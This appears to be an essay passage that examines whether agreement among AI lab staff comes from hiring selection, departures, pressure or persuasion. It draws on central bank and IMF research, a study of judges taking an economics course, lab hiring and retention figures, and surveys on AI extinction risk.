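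This result comes from a small sample that leaves out economists who moved to universities or private firms, and those with no recorded job change within five years. When the team added those with no recorded job change, the link was no longer statistically significant, which they blamed on out-of-date CVs. Estimates of the effect on inflation did not predict promotion. Weale and Wieladek describe the career finding as robust, but Fabo and colleagues point out that the 2022 version of the critique had not retested it.

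A firm link between optimism and promotion would still have two possible explanations. Economists might skew their estimates to please their superiors, or they might all report what they believe and the bank might promote the optimists. The second explanation is selection inside the organization, and it would make senior staff more uniform than junior staff even if no one were afraid to disagree. The gap between central bankers and academics did tend to be larger when a paper had a more senior author, although this difference was usually not significant. The distinction matters for AI labs because outsiders mostly hear from executives and team leaders.

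Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, offered a natural test of whether staff follow their bosses, because its leaders publicly opposed the European Central Bank's bond buying. If they do, Bundesbank economists should find that the bond buying had small effects. They did for output, with peak estimates averaging 0.88 percentage points below those of academics, while estimates from other euro-area central banks averaged 0.44 points above. Central bankers' better information can't easily explain this pattern, since the Bundesbank presumably had much the same information as the other banks. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output, and a skeptical bank may attract economists who are already skeptical.

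A different test found no evidence of simple loyalty. When a paper covered QE by several central banks, its authors were no more optimistic about their own bank's program than about the others. Few papers allowed this comparison, so the test could have missed a modest bias.

Fabo and colleagues also asked the heads of research at 54 central banks how papers reach the public, and 24 answered. At nine of these banks, management reviewed every paper before release. At 16, the head of research had to approve every paper, and at eight, the bank's board took part at least sometimes. Eighteen said that a paper could at least sometimes fail because its results were "not robust or not significant." This alone might explain why every central bank study reported a significant effect on output, since a bank could withhold a paper whose author honestly reported finding no effect.

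In that example, the public record differs from what the staff believe even though no one is afraid or insincere. The survey can't show how often this happens, because many research directors see their job as helping staff write better papers, and the banks that answered overlap only modestly with those whose economists wrote the QE studies. Fabo and colleagues mention one case from another institution, a World Bank study suggesting that some foreign aid leaked into the offshore accounts of local elites. According to The Economist, higher officials blocked the study after it had passed internal review, and the bank released it only after a long delay.

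### Private documents and public ones

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn governments of danger. Before the 2008 crisis it gave few warnings, and as late as April 2007 it forecast that "world growth will continue to be strong." The Fund's evaluation office is independent of its management and, unlike outside critics, could read confidential papers and question the people who wrote them. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) draws on those papers, staff surveys, and interviews and focus groups with staff, managers and government officials.

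Comparing an institution's confidential and public documents directly tests whether it concealed its views. The IMF's confidential briefings before the financial crisis were largely the same as its press releases. They would have been gloomier if the IMF had seen the crisis coming and kept quiet to avoid a panic. In closed board sessions in July 2007, staff still expected strong global growth and raised their forecast.

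But what people say in a closed board session is weak evidence of what they privately believe, because their superiors are in the room. Internal reviews and remarks by board members showed more disagreement. In the autumn of 2005, one department warned colleagues that the most damaging bubbles last until nearly everyone starts to believe in a "new paradigm." In 2006, most staff reviewers, the IMF's top management and many board members were unconvinced by the claim in the IMF's report on financial stability that financial innovation was making banks more resilient. The IMF's main public messages stayed optimistic despite these doubts, so anyone who read only those messages would have wrongly inferred a consensus.

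Open dissent by a senior person did not change much either. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned in a public speech in August 2005 that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to turmoil. The IMF put the speech on its website, and the evaluators found no sign that it affected later reports or the work program. The explanation they heard most often was that colleagues had considered Rajan's scenario very unlikely, though some people blamed a turf war. Rajan was evidently free to speak, but that is weak evidence that a junior economist was too.

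In confidential interviews, IMF staff described both sincere agreement and fear. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded that a cohesive group of macroeconomists really believed that markets would discipline banks and that rich countries were unlikely to have a crisis. They also deferred to the American and British authorities, who had more data and large staffs of respected economists. But several senior staff members said that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career." Staff knew of a few cases in which a government had asked the IMF to replace someone on the team assessing its economy, and the evaluators thought these cases may have led others to censor themselves. American officials had put no open pressure on the team covering the United States, but its members could have been afraid without anyone threatening them.

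The evaluators did not establish how much of the failure was sincere error and how much was silence. They listed groupthink among the main causes and said self-censorship appeared significant, but they described their ranking of causes as subjective. They had no count of staff who privately expected trouble in 2006. Interviews held after the crash are a weak substitute, because it is more comfortable to remember being afraid to speak than to remember not seeing the problem, whereas documents dated from the time don't depend on memory.

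The IMF (2011) printed a reply from its staff, who called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation." They said they had arguably considered contrarian views but misjudged them against a much larger body of mainstream evidence, and that most financial experts elsewhere, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too. This objection is serious because, if the whole profession was wrong, the IMF's staff may have agreed with one another for the same reasons that they agreed with everyone else, in which case the IMF's culture explains less than the evaluators thought. However, the reply is a public statement by employees, so it may not show what they thought privately.

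IMF staff also said that a lack of data on banks' hidden exposures had severely hampered them. The evaluators answered that the IMF had ignored or misread much of the data it had, and that in April 2008 it managed to estimate financial losses of up to $1 trillion without additional access to data. Insiders with privileged information can still learn little from it if they share a theory that makes the warning signs look harmless.

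Years later, the IMF's board ordered a review that asked staff directly about pressure. According to Devex's *Staffers complain of undue influence as IMF pledges safeguards*, nearly one in five said in an internal survey that higher-ups had "unduly" influenced their work. Unlike quotations from interviews, this figure indicates how many people felt pressure, but it doesn't show what they would otherwise have written.

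### The same people before and after

The most direct way to separate selection from change is to measure people before they join and again later, alongside similar people who did not join. Suppose that on their first day, 60 percent of economics students and 40 percent of history students think it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Three years later, the figures are 75 and 45 percent. The 20-point gap on the first day is due to selection. The economics students then moved by 15 points, but the history students moved by 5 without studying economics, so studying economics accounts for about 10 of the 15 points. A survey of graduates alone would have found a 30-point gap but not how much of it came from selection.

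These numbers are invented, but research on economists has the same problem. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) cites several studies in which economics students are less inclined to redistribute money or keener on maximizing profit. The students could have differed in these ways before their first lecture. The paper also cites work that avoids this problem because the students did not choose what they were taught. When China introduced a new school curriculum in stages, the students who received it became more skeptical of free markets, as the government had intended.

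Ash and colleagues studied a two-week economics course for American federal judges, which the legal scholar Henry Manne started in 1976. Business-friendly foundations and corporations paid for the course. It was held at a beach hotel, and the lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

Judges who signed up for the economics course differed from those who didn't, so the researchers compared attendees with one another. For about a decade the course had more applicants than places, and the organizers admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Suppose two judges on the same court attend in 1980 and 1984. Between those years, the first judge's rate of voting against government regulators rises from 40 to 58 percent, while the second judge's rises from 40 to 42 percent. The second judge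 hasn't yet taken the course, so that 2-point rise presumably reflects something affecting the whole court, and the estimated effect of the course is the remaining 16 points. Courts also assign cases largely at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from the two judges hearing different kinds of cases.

Using about 200,000 appeals court decisions and a million criminal sentences, the team found that after the course:

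- Judges used more economic language in their opinions, by about 0.3 standard deviations overall and 0.5 in the early years.
- They voted against labor and environmental regulators 16 to 17 percentage points more often.
- Trial judges sent defendants to prison 6 percentage points more often.

The details suggest that the content of the lectures mattered. Judges' votes did not shift significantly in cases unrelated to economics. The rise in prison sentences was 8 points for non-drug crimes but smaller and not significant for drug crimes. Friedman, for one, favored legalizing drugs. Judges adopted economic concepts, but their use of statistical language, if anything, declined.

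Fear is a poor explanation here, because federal judges serve for life and nobody could punish them for ignoring the course. Ambition is harder to rule out. Trial judges who attended were more likely to be promoted to an appeals court under Republican presidents, and Republican appointees who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. Part of the effect may come from the people the judges met.

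The timing of attendance may not have been random either. In some versions of the analysis, votes on regulation were already shifting in the three years before attendance. Small changes to the method removed this early shift, but Ash and colleagues accept that judges may have signed up because they were already moving in a conservative direction. Shalizi and Thomas's simulation had the same problem, in that people who were drifting anyway appeared to influence one another. The result on regulators also disappeared when the team stopped weighting each judge's years equally. Because the comparison judges eventually took the course too, the design can measure only short-run effects.

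The judges learned real economics, but only selected parts of it. George Priest, one of the instructors, recalled that the organizers gave liberal economists topics far from their specialties, and said that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." The study is good evidence that arguments can change how experienced professionals decide, but it was not designed to test whether the changed decisions were better and can't show that they were.

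An experiment that Ash and colleagues cite comes closer to isolating the effect of evidence. Researchers chose at random which Brazilian mayors would hear the results of policy experiments, and the mayors who heard them updated their beliefs and changed their policies. Because the choice was random, the two groups should have had similar opinions, ambitions and friends beforehand. The mayors also weren't given a stay at a beach hotel that might have swayed them.

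### What would carry over to an AI lab

All of these methods could in principle work at a lab, but most would need the employer's cooperation or an outside body with a right to see internal records.

| Method | What it can separate | What it leaves open | What a lab would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys before entry and again later | Selection from later change | Whether evidence or pay caused the change | Answers that the employer never sees, and a group of similar people working elsewhere |
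| Random or staggered access to information | The effect of that information from selection and pay | Whether the information was one-sided | A queue or lottery for access to test results or a new model |
| Comparing internal and public documents | An institution's private position from its public one | Doubts that nobody wrote down | A reader with access to drafts and review comments as well as final papers |
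| Confidential interviews | Fear from sincere agreement | Motivated belief, and memories that flatter the speaker | An interviewer whom staff trust and who doesn't report names to management |
| Career records | Whether dissent carries a cost | Whether the people who rise are compliant or sincere | Personnel files that include share awards |

Rapid growth makes some of this easier, because a lab that hires hundreds of people a year could collect a large sample of first-day opinions within months, whereas Ash and colleagues needed three decades of court records. The first survey should come before the job offer if possible, since wanting the job may already have changed the applicant's views. Growth also creates queues for things like access to an unreleased model. If a lab grants access in waves, and computing capacity rather than eagerness determines the order, the staff still waiting are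 a natural comparison group.

Even a fast-growing lab, however, has few employees for such a comparison. If 200 employees get early access, 200 wait, and about half of each group supports continuing to build, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 percentage points or more about once in twenty comparisons. The lab could therefore detect a large change in opinion but would probably miss a shift of 3 or 4 points. Employees with early access would also tell their colleagues about the model, so the waiting group would not stay uninformed.

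The IMF's evaluators noticed that high turnover kept teams busy catching up, and that staff covering complicated financial systems felt uncomfortable raising difficult issues on their first visit. If growth means that half of an AI lab's employees are new, staff there might be quiet for the same reasons, rather than because they agree or fear dismissal.

Pay in shares is the largest difference from the older cases. A judge's salary doesn't depend on the ruling, and a central banker who finds that QE failed doesn't make colleagues poorer. At a lab, a public warning that lowers the company's value costs everyone who holds its stock, so disapproval may come from colleagues as well as management. A six-point scale of job titles would miss most of this money. But researchers could make use of differences in shareholdings. Two engineers who do the same work but joined a year apart may own very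 different stakes. If the company's value jumped and the opinions of the engineer with more shares shifted further, that would suggest motivated belief, provided that many such pairs showed the same pattern and both engineers in each pair had seen the same evidence.

Secrecy at AI labs weakens the comparison between insiders and outsiders. University economists could study QE with largely public data, so their disagreement with central bankers needed an explanation other than access to data. When lab staff and outside researchers disagree about an unreleased model, the staff may have seen evidence that the outsiders have not. Unless outsiders have the same access, researchers cannot infer much about selection or pressure from the disagreement. Secrecy also makes documents less useful, because a company that expects lawsuits or leaks may discourage staff from writing down their doubts. A lack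 of written doubts would then be weak evidence that staff agree.

There are also very few employers to compare. Fabo and colleagues could look for a central bank whose leaders disliked QE and check whether its economists disliked it too. Frontier labs offer no equally clean contrast, because all of them have decided to build frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their stated attitudes to risk, but also in their history, their products and whom they hire. With so few labs, almost any of these differences could explain a difference in staff opinion. Comparing teams within one lab provides more groups to compare, but people choose their teams too.

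The IMF's evaluators also had the advantage of hindsight, so they could search the files for warnings that had turned out to be right. Someone reading a lab's files today would find both warnings and reassurances without knowing which deserved more attention, but could still check whether the warnings reached the people who made the decisions.

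## Evidence from hiring, refused offers and departures

No frontier lab appears to have published what its staff believed when they applied, so nobody can yet calculate how much of their agreement existed before they joined. Outsiders have to rely on recruiting material, head counts and the impressions of a few employees. This evidence shows fairly well that selection happens, but not how strong it is.

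### What the labs ask for

Anthropic openly screens applicants for commitment to its mission. Its hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists "Put the mission first" among the company's principles and calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions." Applicants for technical jobs can expect to be asked what motivates them, and applicants for other jobs need "a genuine interest in the mission."

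The same page describes AI as a source of unprecedented risks and benefits, and says that AI developers should compete to build the safest systems. Someone who thinks that nobody should build frontier AI could accept the first claim but could hardly accept the second. Screening for this mission therefore probably favors people who, like Hubinger, think that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic should build it anyway.

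Axios reports that an employee nominated for the task conducts Anthropic's culture interview, using suggested questions rather than a fixed script. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company has held such interviews "since day one." But two former employees told Axios that earlier interviews did not include the question about the stock going to zero, and posts on Blind show that candidates were asked it in 2025. One source said that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. The new question may be a response to that worry, although Axios does not establish this. The change also means that early and late employees were screened differently, which complicates any comparison between them.

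OpenAI's stated criteria have less to do with opinions. In *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a public OpenAI talk, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela explained what the company looks for. He had become its head of recruiting five weeks earlier and had previously led its team on catastrophic risks. He wanted to hire people who were "really aligned with our mission," but most of the traits he listed concern how people work, such as taking ownership of problems, building things quickly, being curious and having a small ego. The closest he came to asking for an opinion was motivation, or why someone wants to join, and he did not mention how dangerous applicants think AI is. He advised applicants to understand how their past work relates to the mission and to leave questions about pay until later.

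Hiring for a working style can still affect which opinions staff hold. OpenAI wants "doers" who act without asking permission, and an applicant who thinks the whole industry should slow down might make a poor impression. That applicant might also do well, since Quiñonero Candela also wants people who challenge the status quo.

This uncertainty is typical of hiring for "culture fit." If interviewers ask directly about the mission, a researcher could later compare the answers with the hiring decisions, but an interviewer who merely senses that somebody would not fit in may leave no answer to compare. In the discussion under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, one participant listed questions that insiders could answer, such as whether being outspoken hurts an applicant and whether concern about catastrophe comes up in interviews. Another welcomed the list but warned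 that if every test for a hidden filter comes back negative, a suspicious person can always say that the real filter is more indirect. Anyone who claims that culture fit excludes worried people should therefore make a prediction that could fail, such as that interviewers reject worried applicants more often than equally skilled applicants who are not worried.

Applicants also filter themselves. Quiñonero Candela said the mission is one of the main reasons people join OpenAI, and that people want to work with "like-minded people." Anthropic advertised for a recruiter whose duties included showing candidates its "mission, culture, and values." The more clearly a company advertises its beliefs, the less it needs to ask about them in interviews, because people who disagree can choose not to apply. Those people never appear in its hiring records, so this filter is the hardest to measure.

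### Who turns OpenAI down

The most detailed public account of these missing applicants is a reply by Leo Gao of OpenAI to Kovařík's post about selective hiring. Gao wrote that lots of people who are convinced AI could cause extinction refuse to join OpenAI. He added that those who join and care a lot about the risk often become very stressed and leave, largely for that reason.

Gao guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues did not take the risk of extinction seriously, and that probably a majority did not take artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) seriously either. He wrote that OpenAI had not often kept information within separate teams, and he did not think this practice determined whether many people were worried.

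Another participant found this insane, given that the heads of the labs say publicly that AI could kill everyone, and asked whether a taboo stopped colleagues from discussing it. Gao answered that no taboo was necessary. He suggested that the average Amazon employee doesn't have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. He said most people see their job as just a job and care more about their pay, their families and having pleasant colleagues.

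If Gao is right, much of the apparent agreement at OpenAI is indifference. The earlier equation sorts people by whether they hold a view, but doesn't distinguish employees who reject the opposite view from those who have never thought about it. An engineer who has no opinion on extinction and keeps shipping code looks like a supporter to outsiders. This apparent support is very weak evidence that the company's plan is safe, because the engineer hasn't examined it.

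A third participant objected that indifference was not normal for OpenAI in particular. Gao had also said that most people who left over extinction risk did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. The participant argued that if worried people refuse to apply, and worried employees leave because they feel sidelined, the obvious interpretation is that the company "actively filtered against people with strong views on safety."

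This describes the result correctly, because sidelining people until they resign leaves the same mix of opinions among the remaining staff as firing them would. The word "actively" is harder to justify. Gao wrote that OpenAI gives promotions and resources to people whose work is obviously useful to the company, and that abstract research struggles there whether it aims to make models safer or more capable. Comparing departure rates could show which account is better. If researchers with speculative ideas about improving models left as often as safety researchers, general impatience with abstract work would be enough to explain both. If safety researchers left much more often, that would suggest a filter against their views.

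Gao is one informed witness, and he presented all of this as a guess. He counts himself among the people who work on alignment, so he has probably met several who turned OpenAI down, but he would hear less about software engineers who declined because of the salary. He also knows only what colleagues tell him, so if worried employees hide their worries, he will have overestimated how many are indifferent.

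Two former employees give accounts that partly fit Gao's. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer who left in 2025 wrote that safety got more attention than critics assume, but that the focus was more on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons than on an AI seeking power. But people's work is only a rough guide to their fears. Marks, at Anthropic, said that AI developers in general believe their technology could cause extinction. He and Gao could both be right if Marks mostly meant researchers and Gao meant everyone at OpenAI, including sales staff.

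### Growth as a test

Fast growth should dilute the opinions of a company's early employees. Suppose a lab starts with 100 people, 80 percent of whom think AI could cause extinction, while 40 percent of the candidate pool agrees. The lab then doubles every year by hiring at random from the pool, and nobody leaves. The share of staff who hold this view falls to 60 percent after one year, 50 percent after two and 45 percent after three.

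Real labs have grown about this fast. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. The engineer who wrote *Reflections on OpenAI* joined in May 2024, when the company had a little over 1,000 employees. A year later it had more than 3,000. OpenAI had grown eightfold in a little over two years, so even if everyone from February 2023 had stayed, they would have made up at most an eighth of the staff. Gao also said the company had roughly doubled every year he had been there.

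Anthropic has grown even faster. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, published figures from the data company Zeki, which uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Since 2022, their number has grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic, 97 percent at OpenAI and 27 percent at Google DeepMind. A workforce growing at 152 percent a year doubles about every nine months, so half of its members have been there for less than nine months even if nobody leaves. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that median tenure across all of Anthropic was also roughly nine months.

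At this rate of growth, the founders' choice of their first colleagues cannot explain why staff agree today. If agreement stays high through three doublings, selection among later hires, persuasion and chilling could each still explain it. If agreement falls, that suggests hiring has become less selective and the company has not persuaded its newcomers.

Several accounts suggest that agreement has weakened. Gao wrote that fast growth had made a splintered culture inevitable at OpenAI, with recent arrivals from Google and Amazon clustering in "little googletowns and amazontowns." *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a clash involving true believers, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and people hoping to profit from Anthropic's stock market listing. Nobody has measured these differences, and employees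 at growing companies have probably always complained about newcomers.

The mix of jobs has also changed. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that analyzes employment data, found that six frontier labs, as a group, increasingly resemble large technology companies. About 9 percent of their staff work in recruiting and human resources and 5 percent in finance, both higher shares than at the large companies. An accountant may have joined for reasons unrelated to AI. Agreement among all staff could therefore fall from 80 to 70 percent while researchers remain as united as before, so any survey should report researchers separately.

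*Reflections on OpenAI* gives its author's view that people who had been at OpenAI longer were more likely to see it as a research lab or a nonprofit working for the public good. This could reflect whom OpenAI attracted when it was smaller, which of those people stayed, or how years at the company changed them.

An employee can also come to disagree with a lab without changing their mind, because the lab itself changes, as Google DeepMind did. One former engineer told Nolan that people who arrived before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." The lab had also made it harder to publish research. Someone who loved open-ended science might have fitted in well in 2019 and badly in 2026.

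### What departures can and cannot show

SignalFire has also compared how well labs keep their staff. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports SignalFire's finding that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. Fortune (2025) describes the same figure as covering people hired over the last two years, but TechRepublic's version makes more sense, because someone hired six months ago could not yet have stayed for two years. OODA Loop reports SignalFire's ratios of engineers hired to engineers lost. The table shows them alongside Zeki's figures for a similar but not identical group.

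| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired for each one lost (SignalFire, 2025) | Researchers and engineers arriving for each one leaving (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

The two ratios for Anthropic are too far apart to describe the same workforce. Suppose Anthropic has 100 researchers and engineers and grows by 152 percent in a year. If it hires 22 people for each one it loses, about 7 people leave. If it hires 2.68 for each one it loses, about 90 leave, which is hard to reconcile with keeping 80 percent of new staff for two years. Zeki's figure of 22 therefore fits the growth and retention data much better. The two companies that produced the ratios may define engineers, arrivals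 or departures differently.

Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, so the 80 percent figure probably describes around a hundred people, all of whom joined before most of the current staff. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warned that retention was hard to assess at Anthropic and OpenAI because both were so small and new.

Even rough figures are enough to set an upper limit on how much departures could have raised agreement. If half of the people each lab hired agreed with it on their first day, and everyone who left within two years was a dissenter, agreement among those who stayed would rise to about 63 percent at Anthropic and 75 percent at OpenAI. The true effect must be smaller, since some people leave because of money, family or boredom. When 22 people arrive for every one who leaves, staff opinion depends much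 more on hiring than on departures. Departures matter more at Google DeepMind, where Zeki's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

Where people go when they leave is more informative. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. At least 60 percent went straight to another company building frontier AI, and presumably few of them had concluded that nobody should build it. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving for higher pay, for shares in companies about to go public, and because morale was low. Some were frustrated by Google's position in the AI race. If people leave because they think their lab is too slow, their departure makes the remaining staff more cautious on average.

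SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. People may be sorting themselves by opinion. If OpenAI's most worried engineers move to Anthropic, agreement could rise at both companies without anyone changing their mind. But SignalFire's researchers explained part of the pattern more simply, by noting that Anthropic was the hot new startup and DeepMind had a large staff ready to move. The data do not include engineers' opinions, so they cannot be used to choose between these explanations.

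### An older survey with the same problem

Even when researchers ask about opinions, asking once is not enough. In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed AI workers for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They tested whether these workers were unwilling to work with the military, as many commentators had assumed after thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to analyze images for the US Department of Defense. They emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and received 160 responses. Of those who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on a project funded by the department, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

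People who had worked for an employer with Pentagon funding were more positive than people who had not, especially if they had worked on the funded project. Employers with military contracts may attract people who already like the military. Working on a project may also reassure people, or give them a reason to defend what they do. Or, within a company, willing employees may join the project while others stay away. A survey that questions each person once cannot distinguish these explanations.

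Aiken and colleagues found some direct evidence of sorting. They asked respondents whether concerns about the Pentagon had ever affected their decisions, and the most common effects were on where they had chosen to work and on which projects. They also asked respondents to imagine their employer bidding for a particular contract. Only 42 percent were willing to work on a project to help American soldiers on the battlefield, compared with 86 percent for one to predict extreme weather for disaster relief. The most common response to the battlefield projects was to avoid working on them. Few respondents considered resigning or protesting in public.

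Quiet avoidance of this kind leaves almost no public trace. If staff at AI labs behave the same way, a team working on a contested project will look united, but that will be little evidence of what the rest of the company thinks. However, people's answers about an imaginary contract are only a rough guide to what they would do about a real one.

Another answer is relevant to Kovařík's argument that each lab could be full of people who sincerely consider it the most responsible. More than three quarters of respondents trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted American technology companies in general. They may have chosen employers they trusted, or learned to trust the ones they had. Some may know more about their own company than about its competitors.

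All these results are tentative. Only 4 percent of the people contacted responded, and some comparisons rest on a few dozen answers. The team removed references to defense from some invitations and found no clear difference in the response rate, which suggests that the topic did not put people off. But they could not rule out that respondents and non-respondents held different opinions.

### Records that would settle it

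Surveying staff before they join and again later would still miss the people who turn down an offer, so researchers would need to follow every applicant to get a full record. The table shows how this could work at an invented lab, using the view that the lab should keep building frontier AI.

| Group | Share who agree | What the change from the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 40% | |
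| Applicants | 55% | People deciding whether to apply |
| Applicants who receive an offer | 65% | Screening and culture fit |
| Applicants who accept | 75% | Refused offers |
| Accepted applicants still there after two years, by their original answers | 80% | Departures |
| The same people, asked again | 90% | Sincere change, if they answer honestly |

In this example, selection accounts for 40 of the 50 points and change for 10. Applicants would probably answer candidly only if an outside body ran the questionnaire.

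People who decline an offer would be an especially useful comparison group. They passed the same interviews as people who accepted, so the two groups should be similar in skill and whatever else the lab screens for. If both groups began with similar opinions and only those who accepted later moved toward the lab's view, something about working there probably caused the change. Researchers should also ask those who declined for their reasons, because a refusal over salary or location means something different from a refusal over concern about extinction. Applicants the lab narrowly rejected could serve as a second comparison group.

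Labs may already hold part of this record. Quiñonero Candela wants complete written feedback within hours of each interview at OpenAI. Anthropic uses its model Claude to transcribe interviews and analyze hiring figures, according to Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*. With applicants' consent, a researcher could compare what they said about the mission with who received offers and who stayed. The comparison would measure only what applicants say to an employer when they want a job there.

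Anthropic also lets rejected applicants reapply after 12 months. People who reapply answer similar questions twice without having worked there in between. Comparing their answers would give some idea of how much opinions change in a year anyway, although they may also have learned what to say.

Outsiders could start studying this without any company's help. Anthropic encourages applicants to mention blog posts and independent research, so some of its staff must have written about AI in public before they joined. A researcher could compare that earlier writing with what the same people write now. People who blog about AI risk before applying are probably not typical of the staff, and what they publish after joining may not reflect what they privately think. But the earlier writing would show what at least some employees thought before they had a salary, shares or colleagues to consider.

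## Evidence on whether inside information changes minds

An employee's old blog posts could show that their opinion changed after they joined a lab, but not why. If test results and unreleased models persuade staff, they should also persuade outsiders who see them. Nobody appears to have tested this by showing outsiders a lab's confidential information and measuring their opinions before and after. Researchers have run such tests with public arguments about AI risk, and the results give a rough idea of how easily people who know the subject change their minds.

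### How far arguments move people

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four short texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

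Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Only 87 people reached the second set of ratings, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed an average shift of half a point. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of how months at a lab might change someone's views.

The differences between professions were much larger. The table shows average agreement before the reading.

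| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

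Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one seventh, so the column probably covers seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, which also funded the survey. The industry column seems to cover 14 people, who could have worked at any company that uses machine learning. Their similarity to the academics is therefore weak evidence about what people learn at a frontier lab.

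Field also found that people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15 percent thought we could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read it, and the experiment slightly supports this second explanation, since reading about the risk barely changed anyone's answers. Similarly, Marks remarks that more senior lab employees worry more, but this may be because worried people stayed long enough to become senior.

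A live event changed people's views more. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. In anonymous polls at the start and the end, attendees estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

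| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views changed most, as expected if the arguments were new to them. Two people account for the fall among the experts. If lab staff respond similarly, a recently hired accountant should be easier to persuade than a safety researcher who has followed the debate for ten years.

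Little else could have changed the audience's minds in an hour, but some listeners may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Forty people answered only the first poll, and some of them may have left unconvinced. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study, and they did not check whether the effect lasted.

The Harvard audience's starting estimate of 50.5 percent is more striking than the change after the event. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. The version that Kestin and Soares adapted had a median of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent. The Harvard audience was therefore about 34 points above the researchers' average before the event, which added about 6 points.

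Self-selection doesn't explain all of those 34 points. People in the Harvard poll were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges, whereas the researchers had typed in a number. The poll also took place more than two years later, after much progress in AI, and most of the audience worked outside universities or were retired.

Another question, worded identically in several polls, was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 70 percent of American voters in 2023. In Soares's audience, 93 percent agreed before the event and 96 percent afterwards. The dates and populations differ, but who came to the event seems to have affected agreement far more than what they heard there.

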